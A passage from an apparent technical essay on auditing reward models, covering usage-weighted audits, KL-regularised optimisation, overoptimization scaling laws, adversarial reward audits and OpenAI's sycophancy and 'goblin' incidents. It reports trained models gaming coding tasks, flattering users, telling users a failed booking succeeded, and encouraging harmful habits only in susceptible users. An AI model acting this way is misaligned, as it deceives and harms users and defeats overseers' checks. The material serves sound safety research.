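| Share of RACE-H in the mix | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

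Sonnet scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the mix of questions hardly affects its overall success rate. GPT-4o scored 91% and 55%, so its rate depends heavily on the mix. The paper's table ranks GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H, but its text ranks it second, so the size of this effect is doubtful. The mixes are also simulated, not taken from real use. Still, it follows from arithmetic that an uncertain profile matters when error rates differ widely between strata, as they do for reward model A.

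An auditor can apply this to the three kinds of prompt by trying every plausible mix. If everyday advice makes up 60% to 80% of use, medical questions 2% to 10%, and coding the rest, model A's weighted error ranges from 5.6% to 8.4% and model B's from 10.2% to 11.2%. A has the lower error under every such mix, so the auditor doesn't need a more exact profile to compare the averages. With coding fixed at 25%, medical questions would have to reach about 17% of use for the two models' weighted errors to be equal.

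Tunctürk and colleagues did a similar check on their assumption that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with a single hazard statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of possible failure rates for their combined system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of that width came from limited test results, so more testing would have helped them more than a better profile.

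HIP-LLM can also be used when a stratum has little data. It assumes that subdomains of the same domain have related success rates, so results from one help estimate the rate for another. It then tries a range of starting assumptions and reports the highest and lowest results.

Borrowing evidence in this way can mislead an auditor about a rare stratum whose error rate differs from the others. Suppose the auditor has 50 medical labels, 15 of them errors, and adds evidence from the other strata equivalent to 50 more labels with a 7% error rate. The estimated medical error rate falls from 30% to (15 + 3.5) / 100 = 18.5%. With 333 medical labels, it would fall only to 27%. HIP-LLM estimates from the data how closely related the subdomains are, so it should borrow less when their error rates clearly differ, but 50 labels may be too few to make the difference clear. The auditor can also prevent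 this borrowing by putting medical prompts in their own domain, because HIP-LLM treats domains as independent.

### Different users, different error rates

A single profile averages over all customers. Zhao argues that a language model's reliability depends on which group of users it serves, because each group asks for different things. If a clinic used the same chatbot for 60% medical questions, 35% everyday advice and 5% coding, model A's weighted error would be 19.9% and model B's 8.2%. A developer who chose A based on the overall profile would have picked the worse model for the clinic.

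The error rates can change too, because groups may want different answers. If one group likes a brief reply and another finds it rude, a ranking that favours the reply is right only for the first group. Zhao warns that the people who judge the answers may not resemble the people who receive them, and asks auditors to describe both. For reward models, this warning applies both to the people who labelled the training data and to those who labelled the audit data, who may be different people.

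Small groups seldom produce enough data for a profile of their own. Zhao suggests estimating their usage frequencies partly from larger groups, or using a range of plausible profiles when the data can't support exact figures. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any claim about the group.

He also wants the decision to depend on the upper confidence limit, not just the estimate. Suppose the developer will accept a reward model only if its weighted error is below 8%. Model A's estimate is 6.8%, but with the proportional split its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 8.1%, so the audit doesn't support acceptance. A's true error could still be below 8%, and more labels might settle the question.

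Zhao proposes that each assessment record include the users, the system version, the profile, the judging rules, a review date and the changes that would require an earlier review. He treats changes to the system, its use and the judge separately, because a stricter judge can make an unchanged system look worse. For a reward model in training, the record would also have to include the policy checkpoint. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments. For a reward model, this could mean judging a few dozen new answers per stratum at each checkpoint and repeating the full audit when the error rates change. He has not tested the framework as a whole, and proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict failures in later use.

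## What does optimization do to errors that ordinary use seldom reaches?

A usage profile can record how often the current policy gives a flattering answer, but training then changes that frequency. If training penalizes KL divergence from the current policy and converges, an auditor can calculate the change.

### From one answer in 10,000 to most of them

For a single prompt, the policy π learns to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, π_ref.

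To find the best policy, take each answer's starting probability and multiply it by an exponential of its score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the result back into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, base their analysis on tilting and say that it idealises real training.

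Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 replies. The reward model scores it 5 points above all the other answers, which get equal scores, and the reference judgement rates it no higher than the rest. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the bad answer's weight by exp(5 / 0.5), or about 22,026. Its new share is

(0.0001 × 22,026) / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.69

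The table shows how the result depends on β.

| β | Multiplier, exp(5/β) | Share of bad answers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 268,337 | 96% | 4.8 |

Every row uses the same reward model. An audit weighted by present use would find an average gap of 0.0005, and a sample of 1,000 ordinary answers would contain no example of the error about 90% of the time. After training with β at 0.5, the average gap is nearly 7,000 times larger.

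Rarity gives little protection because the score sits in an exponent. If q is the starting probability of the bad answer, it takes over half the output once the overscoring reaches

β · log[(1 − q) / q]

With β at 0.5, the threshold is 4.6 points for an answer that appears once in 10,000 replies and 6.9 points for one that appears once in a million. Making the error a hundred times rarer raises the threshold by only half.

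In this calculation, optimization tilts the answers to a question that one customer in a thousand asks just as far as the answers to one that everybody asks. This is because the policy can respond to each prompt differently, and the formula for π* doesn't include a prompt's frequency. In practice, training has fewer chances to act on a rare prompt, though behavior learned on other prompts may carry over. Usage still determines how many people receive the bad answer, so it remains a sensible weight for prompts, but usage-based weights on answers go out of date as optimization changes the policy.

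Best-of-n selection is easier to analyse. If bad answers have probability q and always get the top score, selection returns one whenever at least one appears:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each answer has a probability q = 0.001 of triggering a reward model error, the chance that at least one of n answers does so is 1.6% for n = 16, 23% for n = 256 and 98% for n = 4,096. Selecting the highest-scoring of n answers can make any given answer at most n times as common, because it must be sampled before it can be chosen. Tilting the model's distribution toward high-reward answers during training has no such limit, so a reward model that is safe for choosing among 16 answers may be unsafe for training.

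### When more optimization makes the answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, which they called overoptimization.

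They described the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and then declines. The three researchers chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

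Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument models answers as random draws from a bell curve. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K draws. The best of N draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the policy can gain about √(2K) standard deviations. The number of comparisons limits this gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and nobody can reliably pick the best of a set of answers if the labels contain no information about them. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data don't support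 further optimization.

To test the rule, the team had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n selection, growth in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Under the √log M formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

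That makes collecting more of the same labels a less promising way to fix a reward model. However, the theory assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it doesn't cover labels aimed at suspected errors.

The same pattern appears with a newer kind of reward that many developers now use, in which a language model scores answers against a rubric, checking a list of criteria one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which the trusted score on a harder outside test peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

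In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the judge's verdicts against three stronger models. On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria. Among criteria that it had newly credited since the last checkpoint, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. These later rates cover only newly credited criteria, so they can't be read as a rise from the original 10%. Still, an auditor who had seen only the 10% would have had little idea of what the policy was about to learn.

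With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so better accuracy on ordinary answers helped. But judges who ignored the rubric still preferred the starting policy. The rubrics rewarded completeness, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete and less correct.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. Throughout, the judges credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Training mostly produced more of the same mistakes, so an early audit could have identified the kinds, even if not how many there would eventually be.

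Best-of-n selection can also make answers worse if n is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, more selection either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single threshold and hurts after it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the possible loss grows with the square root of n for a fixed level of reward model error. By the reward model's scores, the selected answer beats an ordinary one n times out of n + 1. This rate depends only on n, so a 99.6% win rate at n = 256 would not be evidence that the answers are good.

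### How the size of the largest errors matters

An average error doesn't show whether a reward model makes a few enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can decide whether a KL penalty works at all. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose a policy gains 10 extra points of average score from errors alone. It can do this by producing errors larger than t with probability 10/t. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for two invented reward models. The chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ in the first, which is heavy-tailed, and e^(−t) in the second, which is light-tailed.

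| Size of error, t | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the policy can raise its score by 10 points with an arbitrarily small penalty by using larger errors less often. Its behaviour barely changes, and nearly all its answers are no better than before. If the tail is light, the penalty for the same gain stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a light-tailed error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves the answers without limit.

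Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger one's scores looked light-tailed on text from a language model, and the smaller one's looked light-tailed on random strings of tokens. This is only modestly reassuring, because both models are old and small, and random samples are weak evidence about the extremes. It also doesn't explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there were not independent of quality, and that whatever earned an answer an undeserved score also made it worse. Flattery and invented facts would fit that description.

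Rubric scores usually lie between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails. But tilting can still strongly favor an overscored answer, because the multiplier depends on the overscoring divided by β. With β at 0.1, an answer overscored by 1 point gets a multiplier of 22,026, the same as in the first example.

### A small error on the wrong sample

Dandapanthula and colleagues give a formula that connects an audit result to the harm after training. Let g be the reference score. The loss is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on g itself, with both paying the KL penalty. In the notation used here,

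loss ≤ (1 / 2β) · C · Var(g − r)

Var(g − r) is the variance of the scoring error on the answers the auditor labelled. C measures how badly those answers represent what training could produce. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability in the auditor's sample, taken over all answers and all policies on the path between the two trained ones.

In the example of the one-in-10,000 error, with β at 0.5, an auditor who samples ordinary answers would measure a variance of 0.0025. But C is about 6,900, so the loss could be as high as 17. The actual loss is 2.9, so the limit is loose. If the auditor instead draws half the sample from the bad answers, the variance rises to 6.25 and C falls to 2. The danger then appears in the measured error rather than in the multiplier C, which audit reports don't show.

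This matters when a developer sets a pass mark. If the variance limit is 0.01, the reward model passes on ordinary answers but fails on the mixed sample. In this example, any reward model that passed on the mixed sample could lose at most 0.02.

Auditors don't usually know where the bad answers are, so Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling. This method samples each answer in proportion to the highest probability it could have under any policy that training might plausibly produce. In practice, the auditor optimises a policy against the current reward model and samples from it, giving extra weight to its less common answers. The method assumes that the reward model is not too far from the truth, and the researchers concede that an auditor typically can't check this.

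In their first test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge using a set of labelled answers and optimised again. With 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels had gone to correct answers. With 256 labels on answers from envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from ordinary answers.

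The second test was closer to a real product. A small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a language model judged how complete the notes were. The judge favored notes with vital signs, including invented ones. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions and then trained the small model.

| | Untrained | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels from envelope sampling |
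|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality by the reference judge | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The reference judge was another language model, so no physician confirmed these figures. The gain in quality over the untrained model is tiny, but envelope sampling clearly prevented the damage.

### Searching for errors on purpose

Envelope sampling still draws answers at random. An auditor can also search for errors deliberately, as in fault-seeking software tests. Two projects from 2026 show how this works before and during training.

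In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited rewards for search agents, which are language models that look up documents and answer with citations. Their starting reward combined correctness, citation quality, the amount of searching and several penalties for cheating. They took logged answers and changed one thing at a time. An edit counted as a successful attack if it did not lower the reward. Because the question and the rest of the answer stayed the same, any difference in reward came from the edit.

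How vulnerable a reward looks depends on how hard the auditor tries to exploit it. Liu and colleagues tested one edit that deleted all the searches and another that replaced a citation with one to a document that doesn't exist. Neither succeeded on any of 593 questions, which they report as a success rate of at most 0.5% instead of zero, using the same formula as software testers. A third edit, which they call citation laundering, replaced a citation with one to a real document that the agent had never retrieved. It succeeded on 4.3% of questions with the first replacement they tried, 6.7% when they picked the best of eight, and 13.7% with sixteen candidates from a different search method.

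They then tested every combination of three repairs. On its own, a heavier penalty for citing a document that the agent hadn't retrieved stopped all the observed attacks. However, adding more checks to a reward can reopen a hole that a smaller set had closed. With a larger bundle of penalties, 3.4% of the attacks still worked. In one logged case, laundering a citation gained 0.81 points under the original reward, and the new penalty of 1.2 turned that into a loss. But the bundle also penalised the original citation by 0.8 for not matching an official list. Replacing the citation removed that penalty, so laundering increased the reward again.

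Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automated the search for reward model exploits. They trained a language model, called the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker was also rewarded for fooling the Auditor, so each had to adapt to the other.

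Next they trained an ordinary policy and multiplied each reward model score by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer was genuine. That confidence averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine answers and 0.21 for 500 exploits. With a power of 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with a confidence of 0.21 keeps 4%. The reward model had scored the two groups 0.91 and 0.89, so its scores alone barely distinguished them.

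The table gives the results for one policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The third column matters to anyone who plans to find errors, retrain and stop there. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped a lot, but the new policy still gamed almost a third of the coding tasks. Its training could presumably exploit whatever errors remained in the retrained reward model.

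Exploits also spread between subjects. A Hacker rewarded only for gaming code became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Coding prompts in the training set could therefore cause undesirable behavior in a product whose customers never ask for code, and auditors couldn't detect this risk from a profile of those customers' prompts.

The method needs access to the reward model's internals, and the model must stay fixed. The Auditor learns what a good answer looks like from the preference data, so if the labellers liked flattery, it may well treat flattery as genuine quality.

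### Would training ever get there?

A defender of usage testing can object that a determined search will find errors that no real training run would reach, and that repairing them wastes time. There is good evidence for this objection.

Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token strings that one of their reward models would score highly. The starting policy had a probability of about 10^(−582) of writing the highest-scoring string they found. They calculated that using this string in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms) and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Selecting good answers in the ordinary way would raise the score far more for the same KL divergence.

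The takeover formula from the start of this section gives a rough test of whether optimization can reach an error. The table applies it with β = 0.5.

| Error | Starting probability | Overscoring needed to take over half the output |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's wrong trivia answer | 3.1% | 1.7 points |
| The bad answer in the worked example | 0.01% | 4.6 points |
| The string found by automated search | 10^(−582) | 670 points |

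The reward model overscored the string by two or three points, so the string isn't a realistic threat at that penalty. An auditor who reported it beside the sycophancy error, without saying how easily optimization could reach each one, would mislead the developer.

The laundering loophole is a less obvious case. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with the original reward and another with the repaired one. With the repaired reward, only 18 of 58,368 training answers contained the violation targeted by the new penalty. For some of those 18, the penalty had no effect on training, because the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question and a penalty that falls on all of them cancels out. The policy trained with the original reward, which left the loophole open, never used it in 3,840 test answers. This may be because the average laundering attempt lost points under that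 reward, even when the auditors chose the best candidate.

The policy trained with the repair cited sources about two percentage points more precisely than the one trained without it, though there was only one run of each kind. The repair didn't make laundering rarer, because there was hardly any to remove.

An auditor can estimate reachability from the number of training samples as well as from KL divergence, because a policy learns only from answers it writes. In a run of 25,600 answers, the number Agnihotri and Kapoor's run produced, an error with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear two or three times on average, while one with a probability of one in a million would have a 97% chance of never appearing. Shang and colleagues' proof that sufficiently improbable errors are harmless over a limited period rests on a similar idea. Tilting describes the policy that training moves toward,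 and a short run may stop long before reaching it.

Neither estimate is safe to use mechanically. The exact wording of any long answer has a tiny probability. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^(−30), yet the policy might express the same flattery in many other ways. The auditor therefore needs the probability of that kind of answer, and somebody has to decide which answers count as the same kind.

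An error can also be easier to reach than its starting probability suggests. Suppose one reply in a hundred compliments the dog's owner, and one in a hundred of those also recommends grapes, so the combination appears once in 10,000 replies. If the reward model gives compliments higher scores, training will soon make them common, and one in a hundred of those replies will still give the bad advice. An auditor who calculated reachability only once, from the starting policy, would miss this.

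KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. If errors are heavy-tailed, the policy may reach the worst ones at a very small KL divergence. A KL figure is most informative when the developer can compare it with earlier runs of the same algorithm.

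Beigi and colleagues' Hacker avoids some of these difficulties because it starts from the same model as the real policy, learns by the same algorithm and is trained with a KL penalty. An auditor could record the training step and KL distance at which the Hacker first produced each kind of error regularly, and report both with the finding. The Hacker is an imperfect stand-in for the real policy because it is also rewarded for evading detection. No stand-in was needed for sycophancy, though, because ordinary training without the Hacker raised Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%.

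## What has usage data caught and missed in deployed systems?

A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask and how they react to the answers. OpenAI has described three cases in which it relied on such data. In two it tested only the policy, and in the other it also tested the reward signals, which revealed the cause of the fault.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the model's behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

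In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it's uncertain how much of the problem came from the ratings-based reward.

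Changes that each pass alone can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and the thumbs reward 30%, the flattering answer is still behind:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.06

Suppose two other changes each favour flattery by 0.04 points. Either one alone leaves the plain answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02 points, and training makes it more common. An auditor therefore has to test all the rewards together, with the weights that training will use.

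The checks OpenAI describes all tested the policy. They included offline evaluations on fixed test sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and an A/B test of how a small group of users rated and used the new version. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

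### Why more votes would not have helped

The A/B test used requests from real users, so a more accurate usage profile would probably have changed little. The problem was that the test treated users' approval as the reference judgement for each answer, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Several experiments have measured this bias. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.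 They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with accuracy more directly. It tested four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no such instructions. In an automated test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than users of the other three rated theirs.

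The participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. Their ratings also didn't distinguish the baseline from a version that nearly always gave in to a wrong claim. However, they were discussing opinions and emails, which gave them little chance to notice factual mistakes. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could also have missed small differences.

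A useful judge objects to wrong rankings more often than to right ones. Users choosing between a flattering answer and a better, plain one may do the opposite. Suppose they object to 30% of the wrong rankings and 60% of the right ones. By the earlier formula for an imperfect judge, they would object less often as the reward model got more rankings wrong, so an auditor relying on their objections could mistake a worse model for a better one.

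| Reward model | True error rate | Error rate by users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually prefers the plain answer | 10% | 57% |
| Usually prefers the flattering answer | 90% | 33% |

The worse reward model looks better. With a thousand votes, each observed approval rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A million votes would cut that to 0.05 points, but the ranking would still be wrong. Representative traffic lets the auditor estimate user approval more precisely, but approval is the wrong thing to measure in this case.

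Averages over all users can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some of these users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged the habit only in them. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests were no different from the starting model's.

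A usage-weighted audit with a sound judge would find harm in at most about 2% of conversations in that experiment. If the audit relied on the users' own thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead, it would find none, because the harmed users approve of the responses. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it.

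### Reactions as a guide to where to look

User reactions are still useful. OpenAI itself notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reactions only to choose which conversations to inspect. Sheahan used language models to search ChatGPT logs for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then to assess whether the chatbot had done anything wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

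One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. A labeller reading the code might have approved it, but the user's dismay afterwards revealed the mistake. Users can also know less than a labeller. In another of the 2024 simulations, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the policy learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

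This kind of search works well for errors that annoy people but poorly for flattery, because a flattered user has no reason to get upset. An auditor who relied only on complaints would miss the kind of error that caused the GPT-4o incident.

### Where the goblins came from

A fault can also be too small to count as an error in any one answer. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its answers asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

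The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the logs down by setting. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with the setting as without it. The logs had located the fault by showing a difference between settings, which an average over all of them would have hidden.

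The usage data did not yet show the cause, because the Nerdy setting came with instructions to use playful language, and these alone might have produced some of the goblin mentions. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to test the reward signals by comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favour the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

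Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others. If playful tasks attract both goblins and high scores, goblin outputs will have a higher average score even under a reward that is indifferent to goblins. A paired comparison removes this effect by measuring

Δ = average over tasks of (mean score with the word − mean score without it)

The 76.2% is the share of datasets with a positive difference, and it doesn't measure how large the differences were. It also doesn't prove that the reward responded to the word itself, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. An auditor could check by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little problem in your code" and scoring the answer again, much as Liu and colleagues changed one thing at a time in their search agents' answers. The distinction matters less for predicting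 what training will do, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, along with whatever words they contain.

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread. As mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's own outputs became examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

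OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Auditing the reward before training would have taken much less work.

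An audit weighted by each setting's share of use would have spent only 25 of 1,000 labels on Nerdy responses. Even if the Nerdy reward had misranked 40% of those pairs, the overall error rate would have risen by only 1 point (0.025 × 40). If the product had eight settings, an equal-coverage audit would have spent 125 labels on Nerdy responses, and the same fault would have added 5 points.

The Nerdy setting's share of use also understated how widely its reward affected responses. A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the setting, and the mentions continued after the setting was gone. When training combines several rewards in one policy, each reward can affect responses to prompts that it never scored.

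Yet neither set of weights would have guaranteed that an auditor found the habit. OpenAI points out that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a labeller judging one answer at a time would have had little reason to object. The problem was how often such phrases appeared, which an average of errors on individual answers doesn't measure. To find such a habit, an auditor has to look for words or features more common in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring answers to the same prompts.

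### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

Both faults reached users before OpenAI understood them. Deployment Simulation, which the company made public in June 2026, tries to measure a policy's faults before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A language model then grades each response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses that shows each kind is the forecast for real use. After release, the team grades real responses in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

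This study is operational testing of a policy and involves no reward model. It used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The sample excluded business accounts, Codex, conversations with file attachments and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so even the company's own usage profile covered only part of its traffic. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

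They compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a fair example of fault-seeking because it consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

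The gap narrows to 20 against 16 across all 27 cases, including those where little changed. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts had produced no failures from any model in that category, so they could not indicate a direction of change. Still, the result fits Hamlet and Taylor's argument that tests designed to find failures are poor evidence of everyday performance.

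The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which was that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers scored both by how probable they made the real counts. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability p, and the behaviour appears in K of N responses, the penalty is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly higher average penalty. There was no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). The table shows incidents per 100,000 responses for some of the categories.

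| Category | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

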